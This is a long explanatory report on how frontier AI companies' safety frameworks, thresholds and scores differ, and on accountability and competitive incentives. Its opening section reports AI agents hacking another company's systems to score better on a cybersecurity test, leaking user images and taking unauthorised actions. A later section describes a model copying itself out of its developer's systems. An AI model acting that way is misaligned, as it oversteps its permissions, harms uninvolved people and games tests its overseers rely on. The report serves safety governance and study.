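# Fragmented AI safety work in the private sector, and how far companies can be held accountable for AI safety

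## What AI safety work is and what it means to be accountable for it

AI safety work is the research, testing and security practice that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. For the most capable systems, most of this work happens inside the companies that build them. Companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called frontier developers. They build similar systems with similar dangers, but each decides for itself what is safe enough, and a wrong decision can harm people who have no connection with any of them.

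In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to try to score better on a cybersecurity test (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In the same month, Anthropic argued that it had no need to slow down and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own models took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

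Each company chose the length of its own pause and the conditions for ending it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic again made its own decision when it put off pre-training its next model until at least January, a delay it announced on 30 November 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

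OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Mills noted that most of the incidents the two companies were investigating in September had caused no known real-world harm. But Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test.

### The kinds of safety work

Five kinds come up again and again, and they overlap a good deal in practice.

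- Alignment research is, in the words of OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), "making AI systems behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". An example is training a model out of reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.
- Testing for dangerous capabilities means finding out what a model could do in the wrong hands or out of control. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. A model at that level can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.
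- Safeguards against misuse stop customers from putting a model to harmful ends. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clear requests for help with cyberattacks while still helping defenders and students, as Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) describes.
- Security of model weights protects the numbers that a model acquires in training, since anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic now blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Nolan reports. That closes an obvious way out for stolen weights, and for a misbehaving model too.
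- Incident response covers what happens once something has gone wrong. At OpenAI, a likely breach of a critical security boundary now sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

All of this work takes substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The different kinds of safety work also affect one another. A company's safety framework is a published document that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In Astra's case, a test result led to tighter security and slower development because OpenAI's framework required both.

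### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Arguments about who should answer for AI safety tend to confuse responsibility, accountability and liability. Responsibility is a duty to see that something goes right. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with liability. Discussion then centers on who must pay and neglects the other questions.

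Suppose a restaurant cook undercooks the chicken and a customer falls ill. The cook was responsible for the chicken. The company that owns the restaurant is liable, so it or its insurer pays the customer. The manager has to answer to the food inspector, who can demand the temperature records and close the kitchen. Any of these duties can exist without the others. The insurer can pay without explaining what went wrong, and the inspector can close the kitchen even if nobody is ill. Someone who cooks for friends at home is just as responsible for the chicken but doesn't have to answer to an inspector.

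Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, developed a useful definition of accountability while studying whether European Union institutions were accountable to anyone. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he wrote that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

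Scholars disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some thought reporting and debate were enough. Bovens included them, arguing that an actor who faces no possible sanction is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as ruinous publicity, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it.

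By this test, publishing a long risk report is not enough, because the company is addressing the public at large rather than a particular forum, and no reader has a right to an answer. The outside reviews that OpenAI and Anthropic arranged with METR, an independent evaluator, come closer, because METR can ask questions and reach a verdict. The companies took on that obligation themselves, which Bovens allows (voluntary audits are one of his examples), but the consequences are mostly reputational.

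The same weakness affects voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law enforces as such. By contrast, a company can be fined for breaking a safety law. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied it, but a judgement against the company could cost it millions of dollars.

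Bovens had public officials in mind. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply his scheme to machine learning by specifying who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. They add that the accountable party need not have caused the harm. A society may choose it for its wealth, its ability to explain what happened, or its place in a hierarchy.

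### Four meanings of "industry is primarily accountable"

The claim that industry is, or should be, primarily accountable for AI safety can mean at least four things, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

It can mean that the company has primary responsibility, the first duty to prevent harm, though not necessarily the only one. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills in September 2026 that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". In this sense the claim is hard to dispute, since the developer controls the training run and can stop it.

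Accountability can also mean that the developer is liable first, so an injured person would claim against it before turning to the business that built a product on the model or to whoever was using it. The developer may be liable even if it took every reasonable care.

Taking the blame first is also different from paying for the harm, because the party blamed is often not the one that pays. AIhub explains that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of whoever takes the blame when an automated system fails, usually an operator who had little control over it. Blaming the developer instead may be fairer, but it does not compensate anyone.

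Finally, the claim can mean that the company judges itself. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, keeps both decisions about safeguards and oversight of those decisions within the company. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of its board oversees the decisions.

Public statements shift between these meanings. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". That phrase plainly refers to companies judging themselves, although the Accord also calls for outside evaluators. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility"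 for AI safety, which fits all four meanings but is far more reassuring when read as a promise to pay than as a promise to try.

An AI developer can be the first to act on safety without also judging its own work, and at least one developer has said as much. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and it backs California bills on independent safety assessment and on standards for AI auditors. Similarly, in the restaurant, the cook acts first, the owner pays first and the waiter probably takes the blame first, but an outside inspector rates the kitchen's hygiene.

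### The problem of many hands

Accountability assumes that someone can identify who ought to answer, which is often the hard part in large organisations. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether they could have done otherwise. He rejected the two usual approaches of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole.

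The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), which listed it first among four barriers to accountability. The others are the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and an industry that owns its software without accepting liability for it. Cooper and colleagues explain that the problem arises at several levels at once. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a product. Separate teams write its parts and borrow others from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them depend on hardware. Machine learning complicates this further, because a business can now build on a pre-trained model that is itself the work of many people.

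In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the company's models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Mills and Sabin report that a third party's test environment was misconfigured and allowed internet access. Responsibility for what followed could lie with the people who chose to run the models without safeguards, the people who set up the environment, or the people who approved the test without checking it, and each group can blame the others.

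Thompson (2017) returned to such excuses decades later in *Designing Responsibility*. The one he took most seriously is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." He argued that if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. If two managers both approve a dangerous release, and either approval would have been enough, each approval would have been necessary without the other, so neither manager can use the other's approval as an excuse. The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer whose defence is that a rival would have built the system anyway.

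Some philosophers think the problem is overstated. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that theorists conclude too quickly that no individual is responsible, mainly because of their method. Thompson partly agrees. He thinks a careful inquiry will usually find more responsible individuals than people expect. But even after everyone has received their share of blame, the harm from an oil spill or a bank collapse is larger than all their faults combined.

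His remedy is to name people in advance whose job is to watch how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, it is clear who is to blame for the next disaster. These overseers must be independent and know the organisation well. These requirements are hard to meet together, because the best knowledge comes from years inside and from friends who still work there. Anyone who checks an AI company from outside faces the same difficulty.

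### The main arrangements, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, make voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House.
- July 2023: Leading developers start the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which, OpenAI says, they develop a shared understanding of threats and best practices.
- September 2023: Eight more companies make similar promises, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.
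- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order and replaces it with one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act.
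- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, in effect since 1 January 2026, as TensorFeed notes.
- June 2026: Trump signs an order on AI oversight, reported by O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*; its review window is 30 days, down from 90 in a draft, according to PPC Land.
- September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the Accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.

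## How safety practices differ from company to company

After the Seoul summit of May 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks. These documents are the easiest place to see how far safety practices differ, because the companies wrote them to fulfil the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the headings they share, but adds that each framework "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management".

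### How a safety framework works

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

The company first picks a threat, such as an attacker who wants a biological weapon but lacks the training to make one. It then sets a capability threshold, the amount of help from a model that would make the threat serious. Next it tests the model. Testers might ask it difficult laboratory questions, or compare how well people do with and without it. They also have to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. A model that refuses to answer can look as harmless as one that can't, so testers often use a version without the usual refusals.

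If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards against misuse and theft. Somebody then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the work to continue.

Models can improve between tests, so some companies set an early-warning level a little below the threshold. Test results can also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that a new model had reached an early-warning level, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. They strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. A company may therefore have to rely heavily on its decision-makers' judgement and act without proof that its model is dangerous.

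### The threshold for help with biological weapons

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that a model could help people with very little expertise to recreate biological threats, or help highly skilled people to create weapons. Both groups would still need a laboratory and materials, which are hard but not impossible to get.

The table compares how four companies decide that a model has become too helpful. Anthropic's wording comes from the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's levels date from April 2025 and follow the summary by Bengio and colleagues. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework that sets them the foundation of its approach. The Google DeepMind and Meta entries follow the companies' 2025 documents, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes at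 length. "Uplift" means the extra help that a person gets from the model.

| Company | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its current standard, ASL-3 |
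| Anthropic, new weapons | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons now require | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| OpenAI, High | The model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Add safeguards and security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet a Critical standard |
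| Google DeepMind | The model gives "uplift in reference scenarios" | Choose from a list of possible safeguards, with a recommended level of security |
| Meta, Critical | The model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" | Stop development (one level lower, at High, Meta does not release the model) |

Suppose all four companies ran the same test on the same model and found that students with a basic science degree got much further towards making a known pathogen with the model than with a search engine.

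Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 protections in place and could keep selling access to the model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, notes that the commitment to these protections holds whatever competitors do. OpenAI would probably respond similarly, but its threshold is open to interpretation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the High level might mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If the model helped two students in a hundred finish, people at OpenAI could reasonably disagree about whether it had reached that level.

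How Google DeepMind and Meta judge a model's test results depends partly on other companies' products. Google DeepMind compares a model's abilities with those of models that are already "widely available", and Meta stops development only if its model makes something possible that nothing else does. An alarming test result could therefore become unremarkable once a rival releases a similar model.

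The responses differ even more if the test shows that the model can stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist. OpenAI would probably rate such a model Critical, and says it would halt development at that level. Anthropic says it would extend its existing protections to more uses. It recommends that the whole industry meet a much higher standard at this point, with security that even well-funded attackers could not defeat, but it has not promised to meet that standard alone. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in cases that its policy doesn't cover. The two companies might end up doing similar things, but an outsider who had read both documents would have no good reason to expect that.

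Comparisons like this one also go out of date quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. The May version revised the threshold for new weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

### Different levels, timetables and decision-makers

Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often companies test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and how strong the safeguards are. Some companies would consider deleting a model's weights, while others would only pause. OpenAI has two risk levels, Meta three, the Emirati company G42 four and the chipmaker NVIDIA five. The same rating can also have different consequences, since OpenAI requires safeguards for a model rated "High" while Meta does not release it.

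The companies don't all prepare for the same threats either. Google DeepMind groups nuclear and radiological weapons with biological and chemical ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts nuclear and radiological threats in a research category, for dangers that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves them out because it considers the studies of their likelihood too immature. NVIDIA includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, which most of the others do not.

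Testing schedules range from precise to nonexistent. Naver, a South Korean company, tests every three months or whenever performance has increased sixfold, and Microsoft re-evaluates its models at least every six months. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies made little or no commitment to a regular schedule. Anthropic originally tested every three months, but after finishing one round three days late, it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

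The effort a company puts into elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities during testing, may matter more than its testing timetable. Two companies could get different results from the same model because one tried harder. OpenAI describes several elicitation methods, while five companies do not show that their testers try as hard as a real attacker would. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers.

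Companies also differ in who makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but they need approval from the board and a separate oversight trust if their case relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. At Naver, the board or its risk committee decides. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils, but its 2025 framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

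### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to put numbers on these differences. They marked the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- identifying risks
- analysing them, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable
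- treating them with safeguards
- governing the whole process

A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A statement that the company "may consider" doing something earned a lower score than a commitment to do it.

The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any dimension.

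The researchers combined the best parts of twelve companies' safety frameworks, choosing the strongest for each of 65 criteria. The combined framework scored 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points more than the best real one. It would include Anthropic's testing schedule, G42's risk committee, Amazon's security measures and OpenAI's board oversight. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the strongest example came from outside the five leading developers.

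So a typical company could triple its score just by copying what its peers had already put in writing. How much it could gain this way varies by area. In governance, the combined paper scored 75% against a median of 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and the researchers suggest that AI companies have simply not adopted them. In risk analysis, the combined paper scored only 39%, which may mean that nobody has good methods yet. For example, no company defines the risk it will accept in terms of both how likely a harm is and how severe.

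The 54% probably slightly overstates the industry's safety practices. Scoring involves judgement, so taking the highest of twelve marks on every question also selects the most generous marking. A practice that suits one company may not suit another. Companies with less capable models can also make bold promises more easily, because they are less likely to have to act on them. G42 came third with 24%, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework.

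More importantly, the researchers marked documents. A company could score well for having a threshold that is far too high, and one with excellent security could score poorly because it says little about it in public. The researchers reasonably argue that companies should write such things down, but a low score doesn't prove careless engineering. Anthropic has since replaced the version they marked.

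### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including whistleblower protection and performance on safety benchmarks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it.

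The table shows the results beside SaferAI's scores. The number after each overall grade is on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered survey | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | 21% |
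| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes | Not assessed |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | Not assessed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | Not assessed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No | Not assessed |

The companies' grades differ most on governance and accountability, where Anthropic received a B and four others failed. The grades are closest on existential safety, meaning the companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that category.

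The reviewers also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. This is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. Without such trials, the companies are judging a model's effect on people mostly from indirect evidence, even though Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on how much the model helps someone with basic training.

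The grades reflect the reviewers' own views. The institute set no fixed weights within an area, so each reviewer decided what mattered most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that the index's approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Its customers can run the models themselves and build the safety controls they need. This is a fair complaint about an index that assesses developers' own safeguards. But Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove, and that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

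The choice of criteria can even change how companies rank. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, and neither ranking shows which company is safer. Stelling and colleagues explain that they gave credit only for explicit commitments, and Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other assessments also count published research and the documents that accompany each model.

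Agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the framework grades, although its own reviewers did the grading. Both groups also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. For instance, the institute could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Its index includes some real-world results, such as reported incidents, but the institute generally has to assume that official reports are true. Checking whether companies keep their promises requires different evidence.

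### The case for variety

Low scores don't show that every company should adopt the same practices. Bengio and colleagues report that there is little evidence about how well AI risk management works in practice. They also warn policymakers that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. If every developer had copied Anthropic's first policy in 2023, all of them would have adopted the three-month timetable that Anthropic later blamed for rushed testing. When companies use different methods, a flaw in one company's test won't necessarily affect the others, and they can learn from it.

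Anthropic has said it hoped others would draw on its policy as an example. In 2026 it stopped basing its recommendations for the industry on fixed safety levels, because it could not say in detail which tests and safeguards future models would need. It asked instead for a strong written argument that a model is safe, though it acknowledged that companies may have very different ideas of what a good argument looks like.

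Variety in safety practices is useful only if somebody compares the results. Anthropic published its reasons for rewriting its policy and a list of the occasions when it had fallen short of the old one, so other companies can learn from its experience. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made to their frameworks in 2025. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether those companies had discovered something or had just lowered their standards.

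The twelve companies' documents also differ less than their number suggests. Nine of the companies scored 0% for looking for risks not yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Companies can learn little from one another's experiments in areas where almost none of them has a definite plan.

Variety is much easier to defend in methods than in levels of protection. Two companies that test for the same danger in different ways may both learn something. But somebody who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it, so strict safeguards at one company do little good if a rival's equally capable model has weak ones. Experiment makes most sense in risk analysis, where even the best ideas of all twelve companies added up to 39%. It is a poor reason for having no internal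 audit. Other industries have used internal audit for decades, but seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention it.

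## Why competition discourages shared safety work

Any of the twelve companies could improve its safety framework on paper by copying from the others. Carrying out those practices would take staff, computing power and time, and a rival could use the same resources to build a more capable model. A careful company therefore risks falling behind. It may also pay for safety research that its rivals use for free, which can discourage it from doing the research even when companies aren't racing to build more capable models.

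### A race that rewards cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

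A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 that neither team knows. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and every win is safe, so each has an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60%. Only 90% of its wins are now safe, but its expected value still rises to 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so it cuts its safety too.

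Both teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that went down to 0.4 would win more often, but so many of its wins would be disasters that its expected payoff would fall to 0.24. A team that returned to 0.6 would also get 0.24, because it would win less often. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own choice. Each team wins as often as it did when both were completely safe, but half of the wins are now disasters.

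In the general case, there are *n* teams, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and a maximum *μ*. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

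### More teams, more enmity, more information

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which *μ* is 1. It gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

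Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and reducing enmity between teams always makes it safer. A larger *μ* also makes it safer, because skill then matters more than what a team can gain by taking fewer safety precautions.

Surprisingly, information makes the race less safe. It is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by taking enough risk to overtake it.

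There are exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, the danger in the table is lower when teams know all the capabilities than when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

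Frontier developers are probably closest to the last column, since they can test each other's released models. Their leads over one another are also short. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

The percentages are not forecasts, because the race model has a single finishing line and gives nothing to a company that comes second with a good product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI development may be a race without an end, and that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers by learning from them. If being first is worth little, companies have much less reason to cut back on safety.

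### Safety research as a shared good

Companies can underinvest in safety even without a race. Suppose a company could develop and publish a reliable test for whether an AI model is hiding its abilities. The work would cost the company 4, and the test would be worth 3 to it and 3 to its only rival. The rival could contribute a different test with the same cost and benefits. The table shows the company's net gain or loss without a penalty and with a penalty of 2 for any company that does not contribute.

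| Company's choice | No penalty, rival contributes | No penalty, rival does not | Penalty, rival contributes | Penalty, rival does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

If both companies contribute, each gets 3 from its own test and 3 from its rival's, pays 4, and is left with 2. But without a penalty, a company is better off by 1 if it holds back, whatever its rival does. So neither contributes, and both end up with 0.

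A company ignores the 3 that its work is worth to its rival. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on others an externality. The company has no financial reason to count the public's benefit either, so the numbers in the table would be the same even if each test also saved the public 100.

With the penalty, a company does better by contributing, whatever its rival does. It ends up with 2 instead of 1 if the rival contributes, and −1 instead of −2 if the rival does not. Both companies therefore contribute, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because a company gains only 1 by holding back. But somebody has to be able to tell who has contributed, which is hard when the work happens inside a company.

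Competition most discourages safety work that mainly benefits others. Companies have their own reasons to do plenty of other safety work. If the test were worth 5 to the company that built it, the company would pay for it whatever its rival did. Similarly, OpenAI has strong reasons of its own to stop its agents from breaking into other companies' systems.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they asked what would lead AI companies to cooperate on safety. They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which still allows companies to compete on everything else.

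In their analysis, a company weighs the possible outcomes by how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Five things make it more willing to cooperate itself:

- It trusts its rival to cooperate.
- Both companies gain a lot if both cooperate.
- It loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't.
- It gains little by holding back while its rival cooperates.
- Both companies lose a lot if neither cooperates.

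Trust alone would not solve the problem of the two tests, because even a company that is certain its rival will contribute gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by contributing. But suppose customers turn against a company that holds back while its rival contributes, so that it gets 1 instead of 3. The company will then contribute if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so, which means trust can be enough once the incentive to hold back is weaker.

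Regulation, liability and customers' choices can all change the payoffs by making a company bear more of the cost of its failures. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also find it easier to cooperate, because one that cheats can expect retaliation. This may help less in AI than elsewhere, because if progress is very rapid, a company might gain such a large lead from cheating once that its rivals could not retaliate.

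Askell and colleagues admit that their analysis is oversimplified. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, and one may neglect safety without meaning to. It may also be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, especially if the agreement is vague. When safety frameworks define "high" risk differently, a company could believe it was cooperating while its rivals believed it had cheated.

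### Preparing for failures across companies

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies similar reasoning to emergencies. Safety frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and include little about how developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would work together if prevention failed, a problem Mengesha calls the coordination gap. In one scenario, a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself. It would be unclear how dangerous the model was, and responders might be discussing the problem with each other for the first time.

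This kind of preparation is underfunded because a company that slows development, restricts a product or keeps staff on standby bears the burden itself, while everyone benefits from the added safety. Planning also takes a lot of work before anything has happened, and monitoring without continued funding turns into occasional check-ins. If the warning signs are badly chosen, false alarms create pressure to relax the rules, and undetected problems let harm build up.

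Mengesha adds that companies have reasons to stay vague about what would make them stop. A company that writes down its exact conditions has less room to bargain with regulators and less freedom to change its mind if a competitor catches up.

The argument rests mainly on theory and comparisons with other fields, and Mengesha does not directly measure what companies spend on preparing for shared emergencies. In experiments modelled on climate change, players could pay to avoid a catastrophic threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even though players wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI companies are similarly unsure which capability will be disastrous. But a company with lawyers, regulators and a reputation may behave differently from a player in an experiment.

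Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would publish scenarios, and companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company might also put up a bond and lose it if it failed to follow its plan. Mengesha acknowledges that companies could file impressive plans without the ability or intention to carry them out. Even so, a registry could start with a few willing participants and help them predict each other's behaviour.

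Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but their finding concerns information about how capable each team is. The registry would mainly reveal how each company planned to respond. The two are difficult to separate completely, because a company that announces it has reached a dangerous threshold also tells its rivals how far it has got.

### Promises that depend on rivals

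Companies' own policies reflect competitive pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would remain "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

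There is a reasonable case for the clause, since strict safeguards do less good when an equally capable rival model lacks them. A company may also be willing to promise more if it knows it won't have to keep the promise alone. A rival also gains less by dropping its safeguards if others may respond by relaxing theirs.

But the clause allows one careless company to lower standards at other companies. If several developers promised only to remain somewhat safer than the worst one, they could all end up almost as unsafe as it is. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

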